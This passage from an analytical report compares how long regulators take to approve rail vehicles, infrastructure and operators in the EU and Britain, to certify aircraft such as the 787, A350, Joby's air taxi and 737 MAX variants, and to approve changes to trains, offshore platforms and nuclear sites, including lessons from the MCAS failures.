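The four-week period also applies to new and upgraded infrastructure, such as stations, track and power supplies. Ordinary maintenance does not need authorisation. Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's rail infrastructure, must also submit its authorisation plan to an internal assurance panel, and return to the panel if the project's scope changes.

One large project can need many authorisations. Crossrail Limited, which built the Elizabeth line through London, received 12 between 14 January and 11 May 2022 for individual stations, the power supply, the radio system and the main route. Bond Street station received a second authorisation in October. Twelve four-week reviews done one after another would take 48 weeks, but ORR issued all 12 decisions within 17 weeks, so it must have started some before January, handled several at once, or finished some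 early. Applicants can ask ORR to treat the stages of a project as a single subsystem, which reduces the number of applications.

In the EU, national authorities authorise infrastructure. For trackside equipment in the European Rail Traffic Management System (ERTMS), the EU's common signalling and radio system, the EU Agency for Railways (ERA) must also approve the technical solution before the company that manages the track invites tenders.

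The European Commission's *Progress made towards achieving interoperability of the Union rail system* (2025) counted 19 such approvals since 2019 and 125 open applications in June 2024. ERA approved ten in 2023, and at that rate it would need more than 12 years to clear the open applications. But ERA says these applications follow the track companies' planning and tendering schedules. Many applicants may not be ready for a decision, so the number of open applications is a poor measure of delay at ERA.

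### The EU's five months

ERA has authorised trains since June 2019. CER's *Simplification of the European Vehicle Authorisation Process* (2026) reports that ERA's overall timing is "consistently five months". CER represents railway companies and infrastructure managers, which want faster decisions.

CER's figure of five months is the sum of the legal time limits for checking the file (one month) and making the decision (four months). CER gives no data for individual cases, so ERA may use nearly all the time available, or CER may be quoting the period its members have to plan for. CER also wants shorter periods for simple requests, such as permission for an unmodified train to use a short section of line across a border. A single deadline for easy and difficult cases gives the authority little reason to finish the easy ones early.

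A decision can take longer than five months and still be on time, because if the authority finds the file incomplete, the four months run from the date the applicant supplies the missing information. Suppose a manufacturer applies on 1 March, learns on 31 March that information is missing and supplies it on 31 May. The decision is then due by 30 September, seven months after the application.

The time limit for the assessment normally keeps running while the applicant answers the authority's questions. Under *Processing the Application*, the authority can suspend the assessment only if it has a "justified doubt" and the applicant agrees to an extension. If the applicant refuses, the authority must decide on the information it has. An applicant who does not yet have a good answer therefore has a strong reason to agree to the extension.

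Applicants can also consult the authority before they apply, which is called pre-engagement. CER says this takes three months, which would bring the total to eight. It complains that applicants must do a lot of work before settling the design, and cannot rely on the opinion they receive. Most applicants seem to skip pre-engagement. By June 2024, ERA had received 187 requests for it on new or changed vehicle types, compared with 685 applications for type authorisation.

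Getting an exemption from an EU technical standard can take longer than the authorisation. CER puts the whole process at about a year, including preparation. The legal period for handling a request is four months, but CER says that it often takes several months longer, and that the national authority then needs another month or two to issue the exemption. A manufacturer that needs an exemption should therefore start about a year before it applies for authorisation.

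Long projects are particularly likely to need exemptions, because the standards can change while the work is under way. The Commission received 228 exemption requests from 2017 to 2023, more than twice as many as from 2009 to 2015. About three-quarters came from projects already at an advanced stage of development. Requests peaked around the times the EU adopted major changes to its railway rules.

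### ERA's record on deadlines

ERA took all its decisions on vehicles, train operators and trackside signalling within the legal deadlines in 2021 and 2023, according to its *Consolidated Annual Activity Report 2021* (2022) and *Consolidated Annual Activity Report 2023*.

Most of these decisions were simple. ERA had received 7,627 applications for authorisation by June 2024, and 91% were for vehicles that matched a type already authorised. The law allows one month for these, and CER says ERA now takes three working days on average. ERA's perfect record on deadlines also covers new types, but an agreed suspension or an incomplete file can extend the deadline.

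Many applications for new or changed types seem to take longer or fail. The Commission counted 872 applications by the end of June 2024, including requests for pre-engagement. ERA said that month that it had issued 510 type authorisations and pre-engagement opinions, so the other 362 applications (42%) had produced neither.

Ordinary waiting probably explains only a small part of that gap. ERA averaged about 14 of these applications a month, so five months' worth would be about 70. Even if the recent rate was twice the average, more than half of the 362 would remain unexplained. Applicants may have withdrawn some, and ERA may have rejected or suspended others. The two organisations may also count applications differently. ERA's 100% punctuality may not mean that a manufacturer has a 100% chance of approval within five months.

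### Where the industry thinks time is lost

For a train that will run in several countries, ERA sends the file to each national safety authority concerned, and the slowest can hold up the decision. UNIFE (2026), the European rail manufacturers' association, wants these authorities to have their own legal deadlines of three weeks to check that the file is complete and three months to assess it. That would leave ERA about a month to decide.

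UNIFE also complains that authorities ask for more documents after accepting the file as complete. It wants a ban on late requests for evidence that only serves to complete the file. Translation adds work because each national authority can require documents in its own language. UNIFE proposes that all of them accept English.

The biggest disagreement is over ERA reviewing evidence that a notified or assessment body has already approved, which CER and UNIFE both object to. UNIFE argues that the law only requires ERA to verify that the file is complete, relevant and consistent. It wants ERA to accept the bodies' certificates without further checks.

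Some overlap is justified because manufacturers and railway companies hire the checking bodies, so the authority's review is the only one by an organisation that does not depend on those companies for business. UNIFE accepts that ERA would have to monitor the bodies continuously if it stopped checking their work on each train. ERA already does some monitoring, and published nine monitoring reports on notified bodies in 2023. Putting more effort into monitoring could shorten the time to a final decision, but neither association estimates by how much.

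The European Commission published an evaluation of ERA in November 2025. According to the Commission's summary, reprinted in EU Reporter's *Evaluation of the European Union Agency for Railways*, the processes for authorising vehicles and certifying operators can be complex and "at times, burdensome". The EU's 2016 railway reforms had saved less money than expected, and ERA's resources had not kept up with its growing workload. ERA (2025) welcomed the evaluation as confirmation of its strong performance and agreed that it needed more resources.

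ERA's deadlines do not cover the months an applicant spends preparing the file or the independent checks it pays for, so the process can be burdensome even when ERA meets every deadline. The EU has made preparation somewhat easier by removing national rules. The Commission reports that their number fell from 13,459 in January 2016 to 796 in June 2024, although Britain's departure from the EU accounts for part of the drop. Designated bodies should therefore have much less to check, but the legal period for the decision has not changed.

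The Commission said it would propose a revised regulation for ERA by 2026. In November 2026 EU transport commissioner Apostolos Tzitzikostas was still promising to strengthen ERA "within the next year", according to ALLRAIL's *57th meeting of the Network of Representative Bodies* (2026).

### Certifying a train operator

An authorised train also needs a certified company to run it. In the EU, the operator applies separately for a single safety certificate, which has its own legal deadlines. Assessors examine the company's safety management system, which is how it controls risk across all its operations.

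*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/763* (2018) divides the assessment into an initial screening and a detailed assessment. In the second stage, the body issuing the certificate and the national authorities each check their own part of the file against the EU's requirements for safety management systems and any relevant national rules. As with vehicles, an operator that wants to run trains in several countries therefore has to satisfy several authorities.

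ERA issued 239 of these certificates in its first five years, including 23 administrative updates. In 2023 it issued 76, compared with 1,837 vehicle authorisations. The applications are separate, so a new operator can apply for its certificate while the manufacturer waits for the train's authorisation. In that case, the slower application determines when passenger service can start.

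## Aviation: certifying a new aircraft type

A new aircraft type takes five to nine years to certify, according to the FAA. The Boeing 787 took about eight years and five months from its first application, and the Airbus A350 took roughly seven years. Each was certified less than two years after its first flight. Their official data sheets show just under five years for each, because a manufacturer that runs out of time can replace its original application date with a later one.

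### From application to certificate

EASA's *Aircraft certification* divides the process into four steps. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) lists seven phases, partly because it includes approval of the production line. The work on the design is much the same under both.

The manufacturer first briefs the authority on the design and applies for a certificate. EASA expects the design to be reasonably mature by then. In the United States, discussions start earlier. *Status of FAA’s Actions to Oversee the Safety of Composite Airplanes* (2011), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, describes a conceptual design phase before the application, in which the company and the FAA go over new technologies and materials. Durations measured from the application exclude this phase.

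Next, the authority settles which rules the aircraft must meet, known as the "certification basis". These are normally the rules in force on the date of application. If the design has a feature that the rules do not cover, the authority writes a "special condition" for it. The manufacturer can also ask for an exemption from a rule, or show that the design reaches the same level of safety in another way.

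The FAA set a special condition for the wing fuel tanks of the 787 and the A350 because both wings are made of carbon-fibre composite. The Federal Register's *Special Conditions* (2014) explains that the American rules assumed aluminium wings. Aluminium conducts heat from a fire on the ground into the fuel, which quickly makes the vapour in the tank too rich to explode, and an aluminium wing usually lasts longer than an evacuation takes. The FAA could not assume the same of a composite wing, so it required both manufacturers to show that the wing and tanks could withstand a pool of burning fuel for at least five minutes. It saw little benefit in requiring a longer time, because by then the fire would have badly affected the rest of the aircraft.

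A special condition takes months to write even when nobody objects. FAA specialists draft a paper on the problem, circulate it internally, ask the manufacturer for its position and publish a proposal for comment. For the A350's tanks, the FAA published the proposal on 8 January 2014, received no comments and issued the final version nearly seven months later, on 1 August. The 787 needed 15 special conditions, five of them for its composite fuselage and wings.

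The manufacturer then proposes how it will show compliance with each rule, for example by calculation, simulation, a ground test or a flight test. These proposals go into certification plans, which the authority has to accept. For the structure of the 787 alone, Boeing wrote 13 plans that listed 904 items for the FAA to approve. At this stage the authority also decides how closely it will be involved in each part of the work. EASA bases that decision on risk.

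Carrying out the plans is the longest stage, according to EASA. Engineers analyse the structure, engines, and control and electrical systems, and test the aircraft on the ground and in the air. The authority reviews documents and watches some of the tests. Before FAA pilots begin the official test flights, the agency issues a Type Inspection Authorization, which confirms that the aircraft is ready.

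The authority issues the type certificate once it finds that the manufacturer has shown compliance with every rule in the certification basis.

In practice these stages overlap. The 787's special condition on lightning took effect in December 2010, a year after the first flight. The FAA's condition on the A350's fuel tanks took effect on 22 September 2014, eight days before EASA certified the aircraft. Airbus had warning, since the FAA had set the same five-minute requirement for the 787 in 2007. But a manufacturer with a feature that nobody has certified before may have to design and test it without knowing the exact rule.

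### Dates for the 787 and the A350

| | Boeing 787-8 | Airbus A350-900 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First application | 28 March 2003 (FAA) | 2007 (EASA) |
| Application date on EASA's data sheet | 1 October 2006 | 15 November 2009 |
| First flight | 15 December 2009 | 14 June 2013 |
| Type certificate | 26 August 2011 | 30 September 2014 (EASA) |
| Months from first application | 101 | 81–93 |
| Months from data sheet date | 59 | 58 |
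| Months from first flight | 20 | 16 |

The dates of the 787's first application and first flight come from an FAA announcement published in AviationPros' *FAA Approves Production of Boeing 787 Dreamliner*. The data sheet and certificate dates come from EASA (2024) for the 787 and EASA (2025) for the A350. The A350's total is a range because International Airport Review's *Airbus A350-900 is EASA certified* repeats EASA's statement that Airbus applied in 2007 but doesn't give the month.

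Boeing applied 13 months before it launched the 787 programme, so its 101 months include a period before it had committed to building the aircraft. They also include a long delay. Boeing originally planned the first delivery for 2008, and GAO reports a three-year delay, which Boeing attributed to its development process and to production problems. Boeing showed the public a finished-looking aircraft in July 2007 but did not fly it for another 29 months. Without the three-year delay, the total would have been about 65 months, near the bottom of the FAA's range.

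Certification itself caused some delay. Dawn reports that an onboard fire held up test flights in 2010 and that Boeing redesigned parts of the fuselage during the safety review. But the 101 months mostly reflect how long Boeing took to develop the aircraft while its application was open, so they are a poor measure of how fast the FAA works.

Boeing also applied to EASA for approval of the 787, which added no time because EASA validated the FAA's certificate on the day the FAA issued it. EASA had reviewed the composite structure alongside the FAA, relied on the FAA to oversee some of the work, and added a few items of its own, partly because its standards differ. A manufacturer that applied to the two authorities one after the other would lose this advantage.

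### When an application expires

An application to certify a large aircraft is valid for five years in both the United States and the EU. Under US federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, applications for most other types are valid for three years. The manufacturer can get a longer period if it shows when it applies that it will need one. The EU rule, set out by EASA, is almost identical.

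A manufacturer that runs out of time can either apply again and meet the rules in force on the new application date, or extend the original application. An extension also brings in newer rules, because under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) the aircraft must then meet the requirements in force on a newly selected date.

Under guidance from the CAA, Britain's aviation authority, that date for a large aircraft can be no earlier than five years before the new target date for the certificate, and no later than the day the manufacturer asks for the extension. If a manufacturer applies in January 2020 and later finds that it needs until January 2027, the earliest date it can choose is January 2022. Any rules that came into force in 2020 and 2021 then apply to the design, although they did not when the engineers started work. If one of them affects a finished part, the manufacturer may have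 to redesign it, which could delay the certificate further.

The five-year period therefore limits how old the rules can be when the authority issues the certificate. A manufacturer can ask for another extension, so the period does not limit how long certification takes, nor does it set a deadline for the authority's decision. Boeing asked the FAA for four extensions for the 787.

This also explains the application dates on the data sheets. The 787's official application date is four years and eleven months before its certificate, and the A350's is four years and ten and a half months before. Both manufacturers ended up with rules almost as old as a five-year limit allows. The expiry rule would therefore make airliner certification appear to take a little under five years consistently in any list compiled from these data sheets. FAA records show that Airbus applied for the A350's certificate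 in August 2008 and that the FAA later moved the application date to 15 November 2009, the same date that EASA uses.

Asking for a longer period at the start does not always prevent this. The Federal Register (2005) records that Airbus obtained seven years for the A380, counted from its application to the European authorities in January 1998, because the aircraft was complex and had many new features. In 2001 Airbus moved its target for the certificate back eight months, from May 2005 to January 2006. It kept the seven-year period but chose a new application date, 20 April 1999, which was 15 months after the original, and the FAA adjusted the applicable rules to match.

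### Counting from first flight

Certification is often timed from first flight because the date is public and undisputed. This leaves out 81 of the 101 months for the 787 and at least four-fifths of the total for the A350.

Counting from first flight is still useful for estimating how long the final tests of a nearly finished aircraft will take, although the official tests start slightly later. The 787 began its certification flight tests in April 2010, four months after it first flew and 16 months before it received its certificate.

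The end point of a published "certification period" also needs checking, because it may be the first delivery rather than the certificate. Lynceans' *How Long Does it Take to Certify a Commercial Airliner?* reproduces a chart of the time from first flight to first delivery, and lists the Douglas DC-9's "certification period" of 205 days as the shortest. Those 205 days end at the first delivery, which came before the certificate. The DC-9 first flew in February 1965 and received its certificate in November, about nine months later.

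### An electric air taxi

Joby Aviation, a Californian company, is developing an electric aircraft that takes off vertically and carries passengers on short trips. It applied to the FAA in 2018, the year after it first flew a full-size prototype. Counting from first flight would therefore make its certification look longer, whereas it makes an airliner's look shorter. A start-up may fly prototypes for years to test whether its idea works, but Boeing and Airbus had done most of the design work before their aircraft flew.

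Joby had also spent a long time on the early stages. In November 2025 it described "more than a decade" of work with the FAA on the applicable rules, the means of compliance and the plans, according to TipRanks' *Joby Aviation reports Q3 EPS 48c, two estimates 19c*. That must include several years before it applied. An airliner starts from an established rulebook with a few gaps, but none existed for this kind of aircraft.

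Joby Aviation's *Joby Begins Power-On Testing of First Conforming Aircraft* (2025) announced that the company had switched on the first of several aircraft built for the FAA's official flight tests. Joby expected its own pilots to fly that aircraft by the end of that year. Early in 2026, Santa Cruz Works' *Joby's Q4 2025* still described the flight as coming "soon". In July 2026, Aviation Week's *Joby 'On Track' For Commercial Flights By Year-End* reported that Joby had "a finite amount of work" left before the flights that count towards the certificate could begin.

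By then the application was about eight years old, near the top of the FAA's range. If the official flights took as long as the 787's, Joby would not receive a certificate before November 2027. A small aircraft with simpler systems should need fewer tests, but Joby seems unlikely to complete them all by the end of 2026. Any commercial flights this year would probably need some other permission.

### Delegation to company staff

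Federal law lets the FAA authorise qualified people outside the agency, many of them employees of the manufacturer, to make findings of compliance on its behalf. An Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) gives these powers to a unit within a company. The unit's members work for the manufacturer, unlike the outside bodies that check trains. GAO says designees do a significant portion of the work of FAA engineers and inspectors during certification.

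The FAA has used delegation since the 1920s and says it multiplies the expertise available. The agency's certification service has more than 1,300 engineers, scientists, inspectors, test pilots and other safety staff, who cover nearly all American civil aircraft, engines and propellers, including those already in use. Without delegation, manufacturers would wait for FAA staff much more often.

How much time delegation saves depends on how long the rest of the project takes. Suppose a manufacturer has 900 documents that need approval and the authority can review 20 a month. The authority would need 45 months to review them all. If company staff approved two-thirds of them, it would need only 15 months for the rest. But if building and testing the aircraft takes 40 months anyway, saving the authority 30 months of reviewing would bring the certificate forward by only five months. Delegation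 could do little to shorten a delay like the 787's, which came mainly from development and production.

Published figures for the authority's own work are rare and old. FlightGlobal reported in 2011 that FAA experts had spent more than 200,000 hours on the 787. FAA crews flew about a quarter of the 4,645 test flight hours. At eight hours a day, 200,000 hours is 25,000 working days, compared with the 20,000 inspector days that ONR spent on the UK ABWR. Spread over 101 months, it is equivalent to 13 or 14 people working full time. AOPA's *The Road Less Traveled* gives a 2003 figure of 16,000 FAA hours over five years for a medium-complexity business jet, equivalent to fewer than two people working full time. Neither figure appears to include the work of authorised company staff, so both understate the total checking effort.

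### The dispute after the 737 MAX accidents

The FAA took about five years to certify the Boeing 737 MAX, a new version of an existing type. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and one in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents a flight control function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading.

Critics argued that the FAA had delegated too much and no longer knew enough about what it was approving. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation authorities from several countries, concluded in October 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS and was too little involved in its certification to assess it independently. It also found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on employees acting for the FAA. In a September 2020 report, the House of Representatives transportation committee called the FAA's oversight grossly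 insufficient and described cases in which authorised Boeing employees had failed to pass on safety concerns.

Concerns about delegation predated the accidents. In 2004, GAO called for stronger management of the designee programmes. The Department of Transportation's inspector general criticised the FAA's oversight of ODAs in June 2011, two months before the 787 received its certificate.

The FAA replies that it has never let companies certify their own aircraft, that its own pilots and engineers tested MCAS in flight, and that Congress had repeatedly told it to delegate more. The last point is fair. The flight tests are a weaker defence, because critics mainly complained that the FAA had not understood how MCAS could fail, and a test can only cover failures that somebody has thought of. The FAA has also changed its description of the aircraft. In April 2020, its *Airworthiness Certification*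 said the MAX had "minor changes" from the previous 737, but by July 2025 the agency was calling them "major changes".

Congress limited delegation in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve each company employee who acts for it, and companies may not interfere with these employees' work. For safety-critical design features, the FAA must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will respond before it delegates a finding. In September 2022 the FAA added a policy requiring companies with an ODA to investigate every allegation of interference and report the result. Their authorised staff can also speak to FAA officials at any time.

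The Act also required a review of Boeing's safety culture. A panel of 24 experts worked on it from February 2023 to February 2024 and made 53 recommendations to Boeing and the FAA. The panel found that Boeing had reorganised its ODA in a way that made retaliation against authorised staff less likely but still possible.

These changes give the FAA more to check, which could make certification longer if its staff numbers do not keep up. The FAA's published range was five to nine years in both April 2020 and July 2025. This is weak evidence that certification has not become longer, because the agency may have updated the rest of the text without revising the figure.

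FLYING's *FAA Plans to Streamline Aircraft Certification Process* reports that the FAA also plans to modernise its general rules for large aircraft so that new designs need fewer special conditions and exemptions. If those rules had already covered composite wings, for example, the FAA could have avoided spending seven months on a fuel tank requirement for the A350 that it had already written for the 787. The manufacturer would still have had to show that the wing survives the fire.

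## Approving a change to something already approved

Approving a change can take anywhere from a few days to more than five years. ERA, the EU's rail agency, takes three working days on average to authorise another train of a type it has already approved. The FAA took 62 months to certify the Boeing 737 MAX, a new version of an existing airliner. The time depends mainly on how much of the earlier evidence still applies and who makes that judgement.

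| Change | Time | Type of figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Another train of an authorised type, EU | Three working days | Average (the decision deadline is one month) |
| Revised safety case for a joint operation, British offshore | Six weeks | Notice period |
| Revised safety case for any other material change, British offshore | Three months | Notice period |
| Revised safety case, Australian offshore | 30 days | Deadline for a first response |
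| Existing train refitted with European train control | One to four years | Industry survey, including preparation |
| New version of a certified aircraft, United States | Three to five years | FAA's typical range |

### Identical copies of a train

A manufacturer that builds another train of a type already authorised in the EU declares that the train matches the type, and the authority authorises it on that basis. According to CER, ERA now takes three days on average to issue this decision, down from five. *Vehicle authorisation* (2022), by CER and the associations of locomotive lessors (AERRL) and wagon keepers (UIP), reports that in an earlier period ERA issued 70.9% of these decisions in less than 7 calendar days and another 20.3% within 14, so about 9% took longer.

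Railway companies still object to the wait, because they cannot plan around an average. If a workshop finishes one refitted train a week and each decision takes three working days, rarely more than one train stands idle, but a company that has to allow a month for each decision needs about four spare trains. The three associations estimate that locomotives stand idle for 10 to 20 days every three years while waiting for authorisation, costing European lessors €8.6 million to €20.6 million a year. However, their formula gives only €17.2 million at the upper end.

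CER wants companies to be allowed to run each train as soon as they apply, with ERA auditing their process instead of approving every vehicle. This seems reasonable for trains that are true copies of an approved design. Nobody can re-examine a train's design in three days, so safety already depends on the manufacturer's quality control, and an audit would test that quality control more directly.

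### Changes to offshore platforms and nuclear sites

A British offshore operator can revise its safety case without approval unless the revision makes a material change. *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* give no general definition of "material", but they count moving a production platform to a new location or converting it to another use as material, and never a well operation. In other cases, the operator must make the first judgement about whether a change is material.

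For a material change, the operator must submit the revised case at least three months before the revisions take effect, and the authority must accept it. The period is six weeks if the revision concerns a joint operation between installations, such as a drilling rig working alongside a platform. The separate 21-day notice for the joint operation can run during the six weeks. The authority can shorten any of these periods.

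The operator sends the whole current case with the changes clearly marked, so an assessor can see what is new and what the authority has already accepted. A company that converts a mobile rig into a production platform only has to add the information that the rig's existing case lacks, and the notice period is three months instead of the six for a new platform. It must still send a design notification first.

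The regulations allow for emergencies in which three months would be too long to wait. An operator accused of departing from its safety case can defend itself by proving both that following the procedure was not in the best interests of health and safety and that it had too little time to revise the case. If an activity significantly increases the risk of a major accident, the operator must take suitable measures, including stopping the activity if necessary, and tell the authority within 24 hours.

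An operator could also make ten changes, each too minor to need acceptance, and end up with a platform that nobody has assessed as a whole. To guard against this, British operators must carry out a thorough review within five years of first acceptance and at least every five years after that. They send the authority a summary within 28 days of finishing. The authority can also order a review at any time, or give an operator at least 28 days to revise the case.

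Australian law deals with accumulated changes more directly. An operator must submit a revised safety case if a series of modifications would together significantly change the overall risk of a major accident, even if no single modification would. NOPSEMA then has its usual 30 days to respond.

Condition 22 of the standard British nuclear site licence requires the operator to classify each modification that may affect safety according to its safety significance, and to document why it is safe. ONR can require its consent before work on a modification starts or moves to the next stage. The operator approves other modifications under its own procedures. Condition 22 sets no time limit for ONR's consent, so an operator planning a major modification has to agree a timetable with ONR.

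Nuclear operators usually classify a modification by how much harm it could do if it were badly designed or carried out. This is a better test than the size of the change, because replacing a large pump with an identical one is a big job but unlikely to cause unexpected problems, while changing one number in the software that shuts down a reactor takes minutes and could disable a vital protection.

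### Why a rail retrofit takes years

EU law sorts changes to an authorised train into four groups:

| Effect of the change | What the company must do |
| --- | --- |
| Stays within the existing technical documents | Nothing further |
| Departs from the documents but leaves the basic design characteristics alone | Get any necessary independent checks and update the documents |
| Alters a basic design characteristic without meeting any test for a new authorisation | Update the documents and register a new version |
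| Takes a characteristic outside the permitted range, may reduce overall safety, or falls under a standard that demands a new authorisation | Apply for a new authorisation |

If a company that does not hold the type authorisation makes a change to a vehicle, and the change falls into the second or third group, the company must notify the authority. The authority then has four months to insist on a full application.

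When a change needs a new authorisation, the authority may assess only the changed parts and their effects on the rest of the train, which should take less time than authorising a new train. CER reports that an upgraded trainset still takes one to four years to authorise after being fitted with ERTMS, the common European signalling and radio system. The figure comes from a 2025 survey in a data inventory that ERA (2026) describes as "indicative but robust", so it is a planning range rather than a record of individual projects.

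The range includes time spent preparing documents for the independent checking bodies. *Intermediate Deliverable 2025* (2025), from the EU's rail research partnership, EU-Rail, assumes that a typical three-year project spends about 30 months on checks by these bodies and six months with the authorities. If the authorities take the usual five months, they account for 42% of a one-year retrofit but only 10% of a four-year one.

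Some of that work is testing. According to EU-Rail, checking that a train's control equipment works with the equipment along the track takes 1 to 12 months, and checking its radio takes 1 to 6 months. ERFA's *ETCS System Compatibility Checks (ESC)* warns that repeated tests delay trains and put heavy demand on scarce test tracks and specialists. The checking bodies are also short of capacity, and CER says they sometimes turn work away.

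Old trains often lack the documents needed to approve a change. CER, AERRL and UIP say that the scope of the existing authorisation has to be defined for about 90% of the vehicles likely to need upgrading, because many were authorised under earlier laws that required less paperwork. UNIFE complains that authorities tend to demand a full new authorisation when documents are missing. It also objects to having to show compliance with general rolling stock rules when only the signalling equipment has changed.

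One change may also need many approvals. The French railway SNCF bought the same new radio module for 5,000 vehicles, but these belonged to 132 authorised types, and each type needed its own application. SNCF grouped similar vehicles so that it needed only 12 certificates from the checking body, but it still had to file all 132 applications.

Disagreements about what evidence is necessary can cause long delays if they arise late. EU-Rail describes a radio upgrade for locomotives in which ERA and some national authorities initially agreed that the owner did not need an independent safety assessment report. The Slovak authority demanded one after the target date for the decision had passed, and ERA then changed its view. The assessment period restarted, and the project lost more than six months. A written agreement on the evidence at the start, which the authorities could not easily reopen,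 would probably have prevented most of this delay.

Such delays seem to be common. In a German survey about radio replacements between 2019 and 2024, 56% of respondents said they received their authorisation roughly within the announced time.

The one to four years apply to the first vehicle of each type. One locomotive lessor told EU-Rail that upgrading each later locomotive took five to ten days in the workshop, and authorising it took another one to three days once the company had some practice. A company with ten trains of ten different types therefore has to go through the long first approval ten times, compared with once for a company with 200 identical trains.

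CER also wants to change the test for when a new authorisation is needed. The law currently requires one if overall safety "may be adversely affected". CER would change this to "is adversely affected", taking into account any measures that reduce the risk. It argues that the present test is unpredictable because almost any change could affect safety. But a company often cannot know whether a change is harmful until somebody has assessed it. Under CER's wording, the company's own assessment would determine whether the authority could check it. CER's other suggestion, measurable criteria for minor changes, would give companies the same predictability with less risk.

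### New versions of existing aircraft

US regulations call a design change "minor" only if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability, operation or anything else that affects airworthiness. All other changes are "major". A manufacturer needs a new type certificate only if the change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate almost the whole aircraft again. Otherwise, it can apply for an amended certificate. It must show that the parts affected by a significant change meet current rules, but unaffected parts can usually stay under the rules that applied to the earlier version.

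FAA guidance from 2020 puts the typical time for an amended certificate at three to five years, compared with five to nine for a new type. Boeing applied for the 737 MAX in January 2012 and received its certificate in March 2017, slightly outside the range. The versions that followed have taken much longer, at least when measured from first flight:

| Aircraft | First flight | Certificate | Months from first flight |
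| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 737-8, the first 737 MAX | January 2016 | March 2017 | 13 |
| 737-7 | March 2018 | Between July and October 2026 | 100–103 |
| 737-10 | June 2021 | 20 October 2026 | 64 |
| 777-9 | January 2020 | None by early December 2026 | 82 so far |

*FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10 for Commercial Service* (Comoglio, 2026) gives the certification date for the 737-10. *FAA Finally Certifies Boeing 737 Max 10 For Commercial Delivery* (Werner, 2026) calls this the end of a "five-year wait", which is consistent with counting from first flight, and expects the first delivery in 2027. The certification date for the 737-7 is less certain. The FAA must have certified it between July 2026, when Aviation Week's *Boeing 737-7 And -10 Certification Looms As 777-9 Tests Continue* listed both aircraft as awaiting certification, and October, when Boeing (2026) announced that the 737-10 completed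 the MAX family.

The 777-9 is a larger version of the 777 with new wings and engines. *Boeing meldet neue Verzögerungen bei der 777X* reports that Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, announced a further delay because the plane's GE9X engines had not yet been approved. In September, Dexter (2026) reported in *Boeing 777-9 впервые поднялся в воздух ещё в 2020 году* that testing would move into 2027, and in November Aviation Week's *Where Is The Boeing 777X?* predicted another delay.

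All three of the later aircraft have spent more than five years in flight testing and certification, longer than the FAA's typical range for the whole process. The 787, an entirely new type, was certified only 20 months after its first flight. An amended certificate therefore does not guarantee quick approval. But the three are all Boeing aircraft that the FAA reviewed after the 737 MAX accidents, so their delays are weak evidence of what other manufacturers should expect.

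Part of the delay to the 737-7 came from a fault in aircraft that were already flying. In 2023 the FAA warned that the 737 MAX's engine anti-ice system could overheat and damage the engine housing. Airlines could keep flying the approved versions if pilots limited their use of the system. But Boeing dropped its request for a temporary exemption for the 737-7 in January 2024, so it had to develop a fix before that version could be certified. A new version can therefore be held to a stricter standard than the approved aircraft it is based on.

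### How a small change made the 737 MAX dangerous

The main risk of approving changes one at a time is that a seemingly small change can undermine an assumption behind the earlier approval. This happened with MCAS, the flight control function that pushed the nose down in both 737 MAX accidents.

Boeing added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines sat further forward than those of earlier 737s and changed how the aircraft handled. Boeing originally meant it for rare high-speed manoeuvres, and it could move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016, after flight testing had begun, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees. A false activation could now push the nose down hard soon after take-off, when pilots have little height to recover.

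Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise a false MCAS activation within seconds and respond with a procedure they already knew from earlier 737s. In the accidents, one faulty sensor set off several alerts at once, and MCAS activated again after the pilots had countered it. Evidence that pilots could manage the procedure on earlier aircraft did not show that they could manage it under these conditions.

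The international panel that reviewed the certification found that Boeing's documents for the FAA had never presented MCAS as a complete, integrated function. The FAA had therefore approved the aircraft without fully assessing the version of MCAS that went into service. The 2016 change looked minor because it adjusted existing software. If Boeing and the FAA had classified it by the harm it could do if it went wrong, as British nuclear operators do, it would have been among the most serious changes in the project.

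A longer certification would not necessarily have caught the problem with MCAS, the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX. The FAA had already spent five years on the aircraft, and Boeing changed MCAS late in that period. A new type certificate would have made the FAA re-examine more of the design, but it could still have missed the problem if Boeing's documents had described an outdated version of MCAS. The FAA needed to reopen its earlier conclusions when the design changed, which required knowing what those conclusions depended on.

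A practical safeguard is to list the assumptions behind the original approval and check each new change against them. For MCAS, the list would have included how far it could move the tail, the speeds at which it operated and how quickly pilots would react. The 2016 change altered the first two and cast doubt on the third. The list takes time to write, but checking later changes against it should be quick.

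The FAA grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months, from March 2019 to November 2020. This was about a third of the time the original certification took.

### The cost of reassessing every change

Regulators would need far more staff if they reassessed everything to avoid judging which changes are small. If NOPSEMA had treated the 96 revisions it received in 2025 as new cases, it would have had 109 full assessments instead of 13. With the same staff, it would have had much less time for each, including the few that needed close attention.

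Reassessment can also discourage improvements. CER gives the example of older national train-control modules that owners will have to remove in the coming years. An owner can leave a redundant module in place and keep maintaining it, or remove it and apply for a new authorisation. CER also complains that software corrections can require new paperwork for every type of train that uses the software, even if somebody has already tested the corrected version. If fixing a fault means months of approval work, some companies will put it off, so a strict rule can leave trains less safe than a looser one would.

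EU-Rail estimates that fitting 10,000 vehicles with Europe's next railway radio system would cost €3.5 billion to €7 billion. Certification, compatibility tests, authorisation and the resulting downtime would account for 45% to 70% of that cost.

An earlier radio change in France took much less approval work. From 2006, SNCF fitted its trains with digital radios after concluding from its own analysis that the change was not significant, and the French safety authority agreed. SNCF tested prototypes in normal service, equipped the remaining trains and informed the authority afterwards. EU-Rail knows of no safety event connected with this approach. But the new radios could also work as the old analogue ones, so a fault in the digital part was less likely to leave a driver without a radio. The result is therefore good evidence for light approval only when a change keeps the old function available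 rather than replacing it.

CER would like qualified companies to certify their own changes up to a set limit, as it says aviation has done successfully for decades. The 737 MAX is a counterexample, because Boeing's own staff did much of the checking. A limit would help only if it depended on what could go wrong and somebody outside the company regularly checked how the company classified its changes.

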